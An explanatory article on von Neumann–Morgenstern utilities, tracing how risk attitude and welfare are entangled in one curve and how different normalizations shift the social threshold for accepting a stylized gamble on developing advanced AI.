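# Risk Attitude and Welfare Weight in von Neumann–Morgenstern Utilities

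## What is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and how does it describe a gamble on AI?

A von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function is a numerical scale that represents one person's preferences between gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the idea in 1944. They showed that if a person's choices under risk are consistent in a few specific ways, an observer can assign a number to every outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Economists use these functions to study insurance, investment and medical decisions. Some economists and philosophers also add up different people's functions to judge what would be best for society.

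If we add up people's vNM utilities, a person's attitude to risk could affect how much that person counts in the total. A vNM utility comes from choices between gambles, so its shape may depend on how the person feels about risk as well as on how much they value the outcomes. Advanced AI is a useful test case because it might bring great wealth or a catastrophe, and people who agree about the odds can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

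### Lotteries and the four axioms

In this literature, a lottery is any option that leads to outcomes with known probabilities. An operation with a 95% chance of a cure and a 5% chance of death is a lottery. A sure thing is also a lottery, with one outcome that has probability 1. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that economists speak of "risk" when the probabilities already exist, as in roulette, and of "uncertainty" when they do not, as in a bet on a horse race. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt only with risk, where everyone uses the same probabilities. That is a large simplification for AI, but it has the advantage that any remaining disagreement between two people must come from their utilities.

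The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms, or conditions on preferences, under which a person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if two lotteries carry the same chance of the same outcome, that shared part makes no difference to which one the person prefers.

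Continuity matters most where one outcome is terrible. Many people who feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10 would still accept a tiny chance of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. No vNM utility can describe someone who really would refuse every gamble with any chance of an AI catastrophe, whatever the prize, because that person's preferences violate continuity.

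Independence has a better-known problem, which Maurice Allais found in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 too. People with both preferences do not maximize the expected value of any utility function over those sums of money. Some philosophers take this as evidence against independence as a rule of rationality, and others as evidence that people make mistakes.

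Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero point and unit. If *u* works, so does *a·u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, and no other function does.

### How a gamble yields a number

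The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses holidays to illustrate how utility is measured. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between. Amsterdam gets a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. You then compare a guaranteed trip to Bangkok with a lottery that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the two options. If you are indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

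This procedure is the standard gamble, which health economists use to measure how bad an illness is. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a glossary entry from a British health-economics consultancy, describes the usual form, in which a person chooses between staying in a state of ill health for a number of years and taking a gamble that gives either full health for that time or immediate death. The interviewer varies the probability of death until the person is indifferent.

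*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain why a number found in this way should also predict choices between more complicated lotteries. Say that a person likes bananas best and coconuts least, and finds a strawberry exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a coconut otherwise. For an apple, the matching chance of a banana is 20%. To find the utility of a coin flip between a strawberry and an apple, we can use the axioms to replace each fruit with the banana-or-coconut lottery that the person finds equally good. The coin flip then gives a banana with probability ½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%. Its utility is therefore 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. The averaging comes from repeated substitution and the ordinary laws of probability.

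The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, and neither is more correct. An afternoon at 20 °C has twice the Celsius reading of a morning at 10 °C, but the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50, so it isn't meaningful to call the afternoon twice as warm. The ratio of one temperature change to another, however, is the same on both scales. Similarly, the utility gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on every permitted scale. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such gaps also measure strength of preference, meaning how much more a person values one outcome than another when no risk is involved.

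### Risk aversion and the coefficient γ

When the outcomes are amounts of money or consumption, a vNM utility is a curve whose shape describes the person's choices under risk. Consider someone who has a dollar and can flip a fair coin to double it or lose it. On average the flip changes nothing. But if the curve is concave, meaning it gets less steep as it rises, gaining a second dollar adds less utility than losing the first removes, so the person declines. Isaac (2008), in *Choice Under Risk*, states the general rule that with a concave curve, the expected utility of a gamble is lower than the utility of its average outcome. Economists call a person with a concave curve risk-averse. A person whose curve is a straight line cares only about the average amount and is risk-neutral.

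The second derivative of a utility function, *u″*, measures how concave the function is, but rescaling the function changes it. The usual measure therefore divides −*u″* by the slope, *u′*, which cancels the unit of utility, as lecture notes from Ohio State University explain. Multiplying the result by consumption, *c*, gives relative risk aversion, −*c·u″*(*c*)/*u′*(*c*). Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that relative risk aversion describes a person's attitude to gambles that multiply wealth, such as a chance of doubling it.

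The simplest assumption is that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of consumption. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, and write the constant as γ (gamma). With zero utility at a consumption of 1, and a slope of 1 at that point, the function is

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or the natural logarithm of *c* when γ = 1. To get a feel for γ, take a coin flip that either doubles a person's consumption or halves it. Someone with γ = 0 finds this as good as a certain 25% raise. Someone with γ = 1 is indifferent between flipping and not flipping. Someone with γ = 2 finds it as bad as a certain 20% cut. These answers are the same for rich and poor.

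Estimates of γ vary a lot. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 of them from 92 studies and found that publication bias had inflated the reported figures. The corrected average is about 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. A value of 2 is therefore not unusual, while 0 is a limiting case, useful mainly because it simplifies the arithmetic.

### The AI gamble

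Now suppose that a society can either keep the status quo or take the AI gamble, which means developing an AI that brings great wealth (AI success) with probability 1 − *r* and a catastrophe that kills everyone with probability *r*. A person's tolerance, *t*, is the value of *r* at which that person is indifferent between the gamble and the status quo. The person prefers the gamble exactly when *r* is below *t*.

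In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones analyzes a choice of this kind and gives a reasonable figure for how bad the catastrophe would be. He starts from what Americans implicitly pay to reduce their risk of death, which implies that the life of a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

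An enthusiast with γ = 0 and a skeptic with γ = 2 each have a consumption of 1 in the status quo, and AI success would multiply it by 10. If the status quo has a utility of 0 and a marginal utility of 1 for each person (a small increase in consumption raises utility by about the same amount), then Jones's ratio gives catastrophe a utility of −6 for both. The enthusiast's utility from AI success is 10 − 1 = 9. The skeptic's utility function simplifies to 1 − 1/*c*, so the skeptic's utility from success is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

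Tolerance follows from these numbers. Write *gain* for the rise in utility from the status quo to AI success, and *loss* for the fall to catastrophe. The gamble has an expected utility of (1 − *r*) × gain − *r* × loss, and the person is indifferent when this equals 0, the utility of the status quo. Solving for *r* gives

*t* = gain / (gain + loss).

For the enthusiast this is 9/(9 + 6) = 60%. For the skeptic it is 0.9/(0.9 + 6) = 13.0%.

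| | γ | Catastrophe | Status quo | AI success | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0 | −6 | 0 | 9 | 60% |
| Skeptic | 2 | −6 | 0 | 0.9 | 13.0% |

The enthusiast and the skeptic would give up nearly the same share of consumption to remove a 1% chance of catastrophe, 6% and 5.7% respectively. They differ more over large gains. The skeptic's curve can never rise above 1, so even infinite consumption would raise the skeptic's tolerance only to 1/7, or 14.3%. The enthusiast's tolerance would approach 100% as consumption grew.

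Jones finds the same pattern in a fuller model, where AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction. If AI does not improve life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is just above 1, but 4.9% when γ is 2. The 4.9% figure is lower than the skeptic's 13.0% partly because consumption in Jones's model grows by 2% a year even without AI, so people lose less by refusing the gamble.

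Jones sets the utility of death at 0, whereas the table has −6. For γ = 2, death, the status quo and a tenfold rise in consumption then have utilities of 0, 6 and 6.9. Subtracting 6 from each gives the skeptic's row of the table. Jones calls the zero "a free normalization", and tolerance depends on neither the zero nor the unit. The AI gamble is a standard gamble with the status quo as the middle outcome. If catastrophe has utility 0 and AI success has utility 1, the status quo has utility 1 − *t*, which is 0.40 for the enthusiast and 0.87 for the skeptic.

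### Adding the two together

Both people want the gamble if the probability of catastrophe is below 13.0%, and neither does if it is above 60%. In between they disagree, so a society that contains both needs a way to decide. One way is classical utilitarianism, which *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) defines as ranking social alternatives by the sum of people's utilities. For lotteries, this means choosing the option with the highest sum of everyone's expected utilities.

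When utilities are summed over a fixed group of people, the ranking of options depends on the unit of each person's utilities but not on where the zero lies. Adding 100 to all of the skeptic's utilities raises the total for every option by 100, so the ranking stays the same. At a catastrophe probability of 30%, the gamble is worth 4.5 to the enthusiast and −1.17 to the skeptic, for a total of 3.33, so the sum favors going ahead. Multiplying all of the skeptic's utilities by ten changes none of the skeptic's own choices, but it changes the total to −7.2. As Karni and Weymark note, a sum therefore makes sense only if the utilities are in the same unit or each person's weight converts one unit into another.

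The vNM axioms provide no way to convert one person's units of utility into another's. Temperature scales do have such a conversion, since two thermometers are enough to check that a change of one degree Celsius is a change of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two travelers might rank every lottery over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff identically, even though Cardiff could be a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other. Their choices between lotteries would not reveal this difference, so anyone who adds their utilities has to get a common unit from somewhere else.

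The table sets a scale by giving both people a marginal utility of 1 in the status quo. On that scale, the same tenfold rise in consumption adds 9 to the sum for the enthusiast and 0.9 for the skeptic. Dietrich (2025) calls utility "a hybrid object" because it reflects both a person's welfare (how good an outcome is for that person) and their attitude to risk in welfare. So when a society adds 9 and 0.9, it is unclear whether it is counting how much better off AI would make each person or how willing each person is to gamble.

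## Why does one utility function carry both risk attitude and strength of preference?

Suppose Juan and Sue get the same welfare from every outcome, but Juan loves gambling and Sue dreads it. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, uses this pair to explain the economist Amartya Sen's objection to adding vNM utilities. Juan and Sue choose differently between lotteries, so they have different vNM functions despite getting the same welfare. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't rule out that they feel the same about risk but get different amounts of welfare from the outcomes. Economists call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help.

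The mathematics is short. Write *W*(*x*) for the welfare a person gets from outcome *x*, and *U*(*x*) for the person's vNM utility. If the person always prefers an outcome with more welfare, *W* and *U* put the outcomes in the same order, so there is an increasing function φ (phi) such that

*U*(*x*) = φ(*W*(*x*)).

The person ranks lotteries by the expected value of *U* = φ(*W*), where *W* is welfare. If φ is a straight line, the person is neutral to risk in welfare and finds a lottery exactly as good as getting its average welfare for certain. A concave φ means aversion to risk in welfare, and a convex φ means a liking for it. Any other function that orders the outcomes as *W* does can be turned into the same *U* by a different φ, so every lottery keeps the same expected utility. Choices between lotteries therefore reveal *U* but not which *W* and φ produced it.

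The argument is the same if *W* measures strength of preference instead of welfare. The two can differ, since a person may strongly prefer an outcome that is bad for them but good for their children. Dietrich therefore warns that we can learn about a person's welfare from their choices only if they are pursuing their own welfare.

### Four explanations of one curve

Dietrich gives four explanations of a concave vNM utility function. Each combines a claim about how the welfare from an extra dollar changes as a person gets richer with a claim about the person's attitude to risk in welfare. The table applies them to the skeptic, whose utility from consumption is 1 − 1/*c*. The welfare formulas are only examples, but like the skeptic's utility, each has a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at the status quo.

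| Welfare formula | Welfare from an extra dollar as consumption rises | Attitude to risk in welfare | Welfare gain from AI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/*c* | Falls quickly | Neutral | 0.9 |
| ln *c* | Falls more slowly | Averse | 2.30 |
| *c* − 1 | Stays the same | More averse | 9 |
| (*c*² − 1)/2 | Rises | Most averse | 49.5 |

In the last row, each extra dollar adds more welfare than the last, but the skeptic is so averse to risk in welfare that the utility function is still concave. The matching φ is 1 − 1/√(1 + 2*W*), which turns a welfare of 49.5 into a utility of 0.9. All four rows give a utility of 0.9, so the skeptic's choices are compatible with a welfare gain of 0.9, 49.5, or anything in between.

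### Two readings of the enthusiast and the skeptic

The simplest reading of the running example is that vNM utility is welfare. AI success then adds 9 units of welfare for the enthusiast and 0.9 for the skeptic. On this reading, both are risk-neutral about welfare, and they disagree about the AI gamble because great wealth would add more to the enthusiast's welfare than to the skeptic's.

On the log-welfare reading, each person's welfare *W* is ln *c*, so AI success adds the same amount for both, ln 10, or about 2.30. The enthusiast's utility is *e*^*W* − 1, which is 10 − 1 = 9 for AI success. The skeptic's is 1 − *e*^(−*W*), which is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The enthusiast's function gets steeper as welfare rises and the skeptic's gets flatter, so the enthusiast likes risk in welfare and the skeptic dislikes it.

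Catastrophe also needs an assumed welfare level. The AI gamble has no outcome in which people survive but are poorer than today, so choices between its outcomes show only that catastrophe is worse than the status quo. Let the welfare of catastrophe be −6 for both people, with its utility still −6. Someone with these welfare levels who was risk-neutral in welfare would have a tolerance of 2.30/(2.30 + 6) = 27.7%. The enthusiast accepts more risk than that, and the skeptic accepts less.

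| | Welfare gain from AI success | Attitude to risk in welfare | Utility gain from AI success | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is welfare: enthusiast | 9 | Neutral | 9 | 60% |
| Utility is welfare: skeptic | 0.9 | Neutral | 0.9 | 13.0% |
| Log-welfare: enthusiast | 2.30 | Likes it | 9 | 60% |
| Log-welfare: skeptic | 2.30 | Dislikes it | 0.9 | 13.0% |

(If the outcomes included survival in poverty, the log-welfare reading would be harder to maintain for the enthusiast. The logarithm falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, while the enthusiast's utility falls only to −1. No finite level of welfare could then make death worse than every degree of poverty, as the enthusiast's utilities require.)

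Other gambles over the same outcomes don't show which reading is right. The enthusiast finds a coin flip between the status quo and AI success as good as a certain consumption of 5.5, and the skeptic finds it as good as 1.82. If utility is welfare, this is because those amounts give each of them half the welfare of success. On the log-welfare reading, half the welfare of success takes a consumption of √10, or 3.16, for both. The enthusiast wants more than that to give up the gamble because they like the risk, and the skeptic accepts less to avoid it. Both readings also fit any other lottery, since its expected utility is the same on both.

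The total welfare at stake does change. At a catastrophe probability of 30%, the two people's expected utilities add up to 3.33, which favors the gamble. If the log-welfare reading is right, each person's expected welfare is 0.7 × 2.30 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.19, so the gamble lowers the total by 0.38. The enthusiast would still want to take it. A society that cared only about expected welfare would refuse, but it couldn't tell from anyone's choices between lotteries that it should.

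Evidence that doesn't come from gambles might favor one reading. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) uses the example of preferring $1 billion for certain to an even chance of $2 billion or nothing. The natural explanation is that the first billion buys far more of value than the second. That judgment about money involves no risk, and it makes a straight-line relationship between the enthusiast's money and welfare hard to believe. But it doesn't show that the falling value of money fully explains anyone's caution.

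### Bernoulli argued from the value of money

The idea that utility is welfare goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In his day, mathematicians valued a gamble at its average payout. Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) gives a counterexample in which a very poor man gets a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought it sensible for this man to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and foolish for a rich man to refuse to buy it at that price.

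Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra ducat matters more to the poor, and he argued for this without appealing to risk. He compared a man with 100,000 ducats to a man with 100,000 half-ducats. A half-ducat means as much to the poorer man as a ducat does to the richer one, so a gain of one ducat brings the poorer man twice as much utility. Bernoulli supposed that, in general, a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to a person's existing wealth. Adding up such gains produces a logarithm, which is the curve with γ = 1.

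Bernoulli valued a gamble by its average utility instead of its average payout. Someone with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin flip ends up with 50 or 150. By his rule, this is as good as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so taking the bet is as bad as losing 13. He called this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether".

Dietrich points out that averaging utility assumes people are neutral to risk in welfare. Bernoulli explained why people might be cautious with ducats, but he gave no reason why they should not also be cautious with utility itself. The philosopher John Broome later gave the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" to the view that vNM utility measures welfare. Bernoulli did not add up different people's utilities. He accepted that one ducat means more to some men than many ducats mean to poorer men, but set the matter aside because his theory concerned one individual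 at a time.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with choices

Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras also wrote about utility without reference to risk. Their law of diminishing marginal utility was a claim about how much good an extra unit of consumption does. In the 1930s and 1940s, as Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*, economists rebuilt their theories on preferences and seemed to have eliminated utility permanently. Almost immediately, von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back a numerical version of it.

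Von Neumann and Morgenstern reversed Bernoulli's approach by deriving a utility scale from choices between gambles. In one of their examples, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is stronger, they suggested offering the person either a cup of coffee or a glass that is equally likely to contain tea or milk. If the person takes the coffee, they wrote, it is plausible to estimate that the preference for coffee over milk is stronger. But a cautious person might take the coffee to be sure of avoiding milk, even if tea would be the bigger improvement, so the inference works only for someone who is risk-neutral about welfare.

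A few pages later, von Neumann and Morgenstern denied assuming that one preference can exceed another. They needed to assume only that people can rank outcomes and probabilistic combinations of outcomes. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had already noticed that direct comparisons of preference differences would be enough to fix a numerical scale, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe such comparisons reliably. They remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing that can legitimately be averaged. Readers can therefore find support in their text for treating vNM utility either as strength of preference or as a convenient summary of choices.

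They also asked whether people might get utility or disutility from the act of taking a chance itself, and concluded that their axioms left no consistent way to express this. In the Cardiff holiday example, someone who loved gambling for its own sake might prefer a 99% chance of Cardiff and a 1% chance of Bangkok to a certain trip to Cardiff, their favorite city. No vNM utility can describe this choice, because any weighted average of 1 (Cardiff) and 3/4 (Bangkok) is below 1. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) thought that neglecting this point had led to many misinterpretations of vNM utility. The point also exposes a weakness in the story of Juan and Sue, since a thrill or dread that comes from gambling itself may break the axioms. A clearer case is a person who has no particular feelings about gambling but gives more weight to avoiding low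 welfare than to reaching high welfare.

### The warnings of the 1950s

Several economists soon warned against treating vNM utility as a measure of welfare. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow assumed that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he explained why von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem had not changed his mind. We could square their scale, call the result utility, and say that the person maximizes the expected value of its square root. This would describe exactly the same choices.

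Squaring the holiday utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff turns 0, 3/4 and 1 into 0, 9/16 and 1. The gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is now 9/7 times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff, instead of three times. The original scale is more convenient because it lets us predict choices by taking a plain average, but that is no evidence that its gaps measure how much better one holiday is than another. Arrow thought that giving the vNM scale ethical significance would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income.

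The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, who had used vNM utility to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, were also wary of reading welfare into it. Alaoui and Penta report that Friedman wanted to call the function a "choice-generating function" to distinguish it from older ideas of utility. In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg argued that the older economists and von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the word "utility" for two quantities, which they would measure differently and which need not agree. In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed reading strength of preference into vNM utility as a common fallacy. A larger utility gap between A and B than between C and D, they wrote, doesn't imply that the person prefers the change from B to A more strongly than the change from D to C.

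This became the orthodox position. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the scale is cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the gaps between its values are meaningful, only because of how it represents lotteries, and "is not cardinal utility in any other context". The warnings show that choices between lotteries can't prove that vNM utility is welfare, but it still could be, and Harsanyi, Broome and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have all questioned whether the two are distinct.

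### Risk aversion and Yaari's complaint

In the mid-1960s Arrow and John Pratt introduced −*u″*/*u′*, from which γ comes, and called it a measure of risk aversion. Dietrich thinks this name caused some confusion because it hides the role of welfare. If utility is welfare, the skeptic's γ of 2 comes entirely from the falling value of extra consumption. If welfare is instead the logarithm of consumption, that falling value contributes 1 and aversion to risk in welfare contributes the other 1. On this second reading, the enthusiast's γ is 0 because a liking for risk in welfare exactly cancels the falling value of extra consumption. So a person whom economists call risk-neutral may still like or dislike risk in welfare.

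Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, complained that expected utility theory leaves a person's attitudes to risk and to wealth "forever bonded together", although they are "horses of different colors". His alternative represents the attitude to risk by adjusting the probabilities. Someone who treats a 50% chance of winning as if it were 40% values a coin flip for $100 at $40, even if every dollar is worth the same to them. One attraction of this theory was that it allowed a company to maximize profit and still buy insurance, as many do. Economists had inferred that a profit-maximizing company must be risk-neutral because it values every dollar equally. However, people who choose as Yaari describes violate the independence axiom.

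Alaoui and Penta dispute that expected utility theory ties risk attitude to strength of preference. The axioms allow two people to value money in the same way and still accept different gambles because one dislikes risk more. Alaoui and Penta are right about this, but Yaari's complaint still applies to what an observer can learn from lotteries over money, which yield only one utility curve for each person. To get the missing information, they imagine a second good and ask how much of it a person would exchange for money when no risk is involved.

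## How does the choice of scale decide how much each person counts?

Choices between lotteries do not determine the zero or unit of a person's vNM utility, so anyone who adds up several people's utilities must first pick one utility function for each person. A rule for making this choice is called a normalization, and Pivato notes that talk of summing vNM utilities presupposes one.

Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, are willing to treat a suitably scaled vNM utility as a measure of well-being, but their principles don't determine how to scale each person's function, so someone has to choose the scale on ethical grounds.

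### The social threshold is a weighted average of tolerances

For the AI gamble, we can work out exactly what the choice of unit does. Start with a reference scale on which catastrophe is 0 and AI success is 1 for everyone. The status quo then has utility 1 − *t* for a person with tolerance *t*. The gamble brings success with probability 1 − *r*, so its expected utility is 1 − *r* for everyone. A person's advantage from the gamble over the status quo is therefore

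(1 − *r*) − (1 − *t*) = *t* − *r*.

At a catastrophe probability of 30%, this is 0.30 for the enthusiast and −0.17 for the skeptic.

Now suppose that society multiplies each person's utilities by a positive weight *w* and adds the results. It accepts the gamble when the weighted advantages add up to more than zero:

*w*₁(*t*₁ − *r*) + *w*₂(*t*₂ − *r*) + … > 0.

Moving *r* to the other side gives

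*r* < (*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

The right-hand side is the weighted mean of people's tolerances. It is the social threshold, the catastrophe probability below which society goes ahead. It always lies between the lowest and the highest tolerance, so society accepts any gamble that everyone wants and refuses any gamble that nobody wants. When people disagree, the decision depends on the weights. With one enthusiast and one skeptic, the choice of weights can put the threshold anywhere between 13.0% and 60%.

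Every normalization amounts to a choice of these weights, even if its proposer never mentions them. For example, a normalization that gives everyone the same utility gap between two outcomes multiplies each person's utilities by 1/*g*, where *g* is that person's gap on the reference scale. This multiplier is the person's implicit weight.

### Which two outcomes to fix

A simple way to normalize is to pick two outcomes and give them the values 0 and 1 for everyone. The AI gamble has three outcomes, so there are three possible pairs. The table shows the resulting utilities in the order catastrophe, status quo, AI success.

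| Outcomes fixed at 0 and 1 | Enthusiast | Skeptic | Implicit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe and success | 0, 0.40, 1 | 0, 0.87, 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe and status quo | 0, 1, 2.5 | 0, 1, 1.15 | 1/(1 − *t*) |
| Status quo and success | −0.67, 0, 1 | −6.67, 0, 1 | 1/*t* |

Two people with different risk tolerances can have the same utilities for two of the outcomes but never for all three, so their whole disagreement appears in the utility of the remaining outcome. If we set the utilities of catastrophe and the status quo equal for both people, success appears to be ten times as large a gain for the enthusiast as for the skeptic. If we instead set the status quo and success equal, catastrophe appears to be ten times as large a loss for the skeptic as for the enthusiast. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) make the general point in *Fair Utilitarianism* that no normalization gives people with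 different risk preferences the same expected utility whenever they face the same risk.

**Catastrophe and success.** Everyone has a weight of 1, so the threshold is the average of 60% and 13.0%, which is 36.5%. In this example the scale is that of relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 before adding. Fleurbaey and Zuber found the literature vague about where the idea came from. Arrow credited the philosopher Abraham Kaplan in 1951, apparently on the basis of a conversation, while Luce and Raiffa described the scale in 1957 without naming a source. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens named relative utilitarianism in 1999, and several economists have derived it from axioms. The standard gamble already puts a person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so in one sense the idea is as old as vNM utility. But the standard gamble does not justify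 using that scale to compare different people.

**Catastrophe and the status quo.** The weights are 2.5 for the enthusiast and 1.15 for the skeptic, and the threshold rises to 45.2%. The smallest chance of success that a person demands before taking the gamble is 1 − *t*. On this scale, society divides the actual chance of success by the chance each person demands, and goes ahead if the average of these ratios is above 1. This favors the enthusiast because a person who demands only a very small chance of success can have a very large ratio. At a catastrophe probability of 30%, the ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for the enthusiast and 0.7/0.87 = 0.80 for the skeptic, so the average is 1.28 and society accepts the gamble.

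The closest published proposal comes from the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who sets the worst outcome to 0 and life at a poverty level to 1. Adler and Decancq describe a more general version that uses a "high" and a "low" bundle, chosen so that everyone with the high bundle is equally well off whatever their preferences, and likewise for the low bundle. Choosing such bundles requires a claim about welfare, so this approach would support fixing catastrophe and the status quo only if the enthusiast and the skeptic are equally well off today and would lose equally much by dying.

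**The status quo and success.** The weights are 1.67 for the enthusiast and 7.67 for the skeptic, and the threshold falls to 21.4%. Society now divides the actual probability of catastrophe by each person's tolerance and goes ahead if the average ratio is below 1. At a 30% probability, the ratios are 0.5 and 2.3, which average 1.4, so society refuses. This time, a person who tolerates very little risk can have a very large ratio.

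This scale comes from the theory of bargaining. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, studies an arbitrator who sets each person's utility to 0 if the parties fail to agree and to 1 at that person's best alternative, and then picks the option with the highest sum of utilities. Peitler derives this rule from axioms, two of which require that the arbitrator never gain or lose by choosing at random among the best options. Peitler traces the rule to work by Cao in 1982. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, argued for it from axioms of fairness and consistency.

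However, the analogy with bargaining is imperfect because Peitler considers only options that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. A skeptic with a veto would block the AI gamble at any catastrophe probability above 13.0%, and no one would need to add up utilities. Bargaining theory therefore gives no direct reason to use this scale in a society that can overrule the skeptic.

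### Giving everyone the same variance

A normalization can also use all the outcomes at once. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose giving everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They mainly consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh several. The problem has the same form because moral theories have no common unit either. They aim to give every theory, or every person, "equal say".

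Suppose we count the three outcomes of the AI gamble equally. On the reference scale their utilities are 0, 1 − *t* and 1, with a mean of (2 − *t*)/3. Working out the variance gives

(2/9) × (1 − *t* + *t*²).

To equalize the variance, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so the implicit weight is proportional to 1/√(1 − *t* + *t*²). This is 1.15 for the enthusiast and 1.06 for the skeptic, and the threshold is 37.4%. The expression under the root is 1 when *t* is 0 or 1, and falls to a minimum of 3/4 when *t* is one half. So no one can count for over 15.5% more than anyone else, and the threshold stays close to the plain average.

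Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give two arguments for using variance, one of which is geometrical. If there are three outcomes, a person's three utilities are the coordinates of a point in space. Someone who is indifferent between all the outcomes has three equal coordinates, so they lie on the diagonal line through the origin and have no influence on which option has the highest sum of utilities. The further a point is from the diagonal, the more influence the person has, so giving people equal say means putting their points at equal distances from the diagonal. Straight-line distance from the diagonal is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

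The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote. Because the stakes of a decision matter as well as which theory wins it, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask how much a tiny increase in our confidence in a theory would improve our decisions by that theory's own standard. They prove that equal variance is the only normalization that makes this improvement the same for every theory, if we also measure the improvement on the normalized scale.

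Both arguments depend on choices that someone could make differently. The geometrical argument supports equal ranges if we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, and equal average distance from the median if we add up the differences. The voting argument supports equal average differences between pairs of options if we ignore the stakes. For the AI gamble, these alternatives all give everyone a weight of 1. Whatever the person's tolerance, the distances from the middle outcome add up to (1 − *t*) + *t* = 1, and the gaps between the three pairs add up to 2. Using any of these alternatives instead of variance moves the threshold by less than one percentage point.

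Other statistical scales make more difference. In 1970 Sen mentioned a scale that sets a person's worst option to 0 and the sum of their utilities to 1, which seemed no less fair than the scale that runs from 0 to 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, reports that having utilities sum to 1 is a standard assumption among computer scientists who study voting and the allocation of goods, partly because it resembles giving each voter one vote to spread over the options. With catastrophe at 0, Sen's scale gives a weight of 1/(2 − *t*) and a threshold of 39.9%. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't instead equalize the gap between the mean and the maximum. Doing so gives a weight proportional to 1/(1 + *t*) and a threshold of 32.5%.

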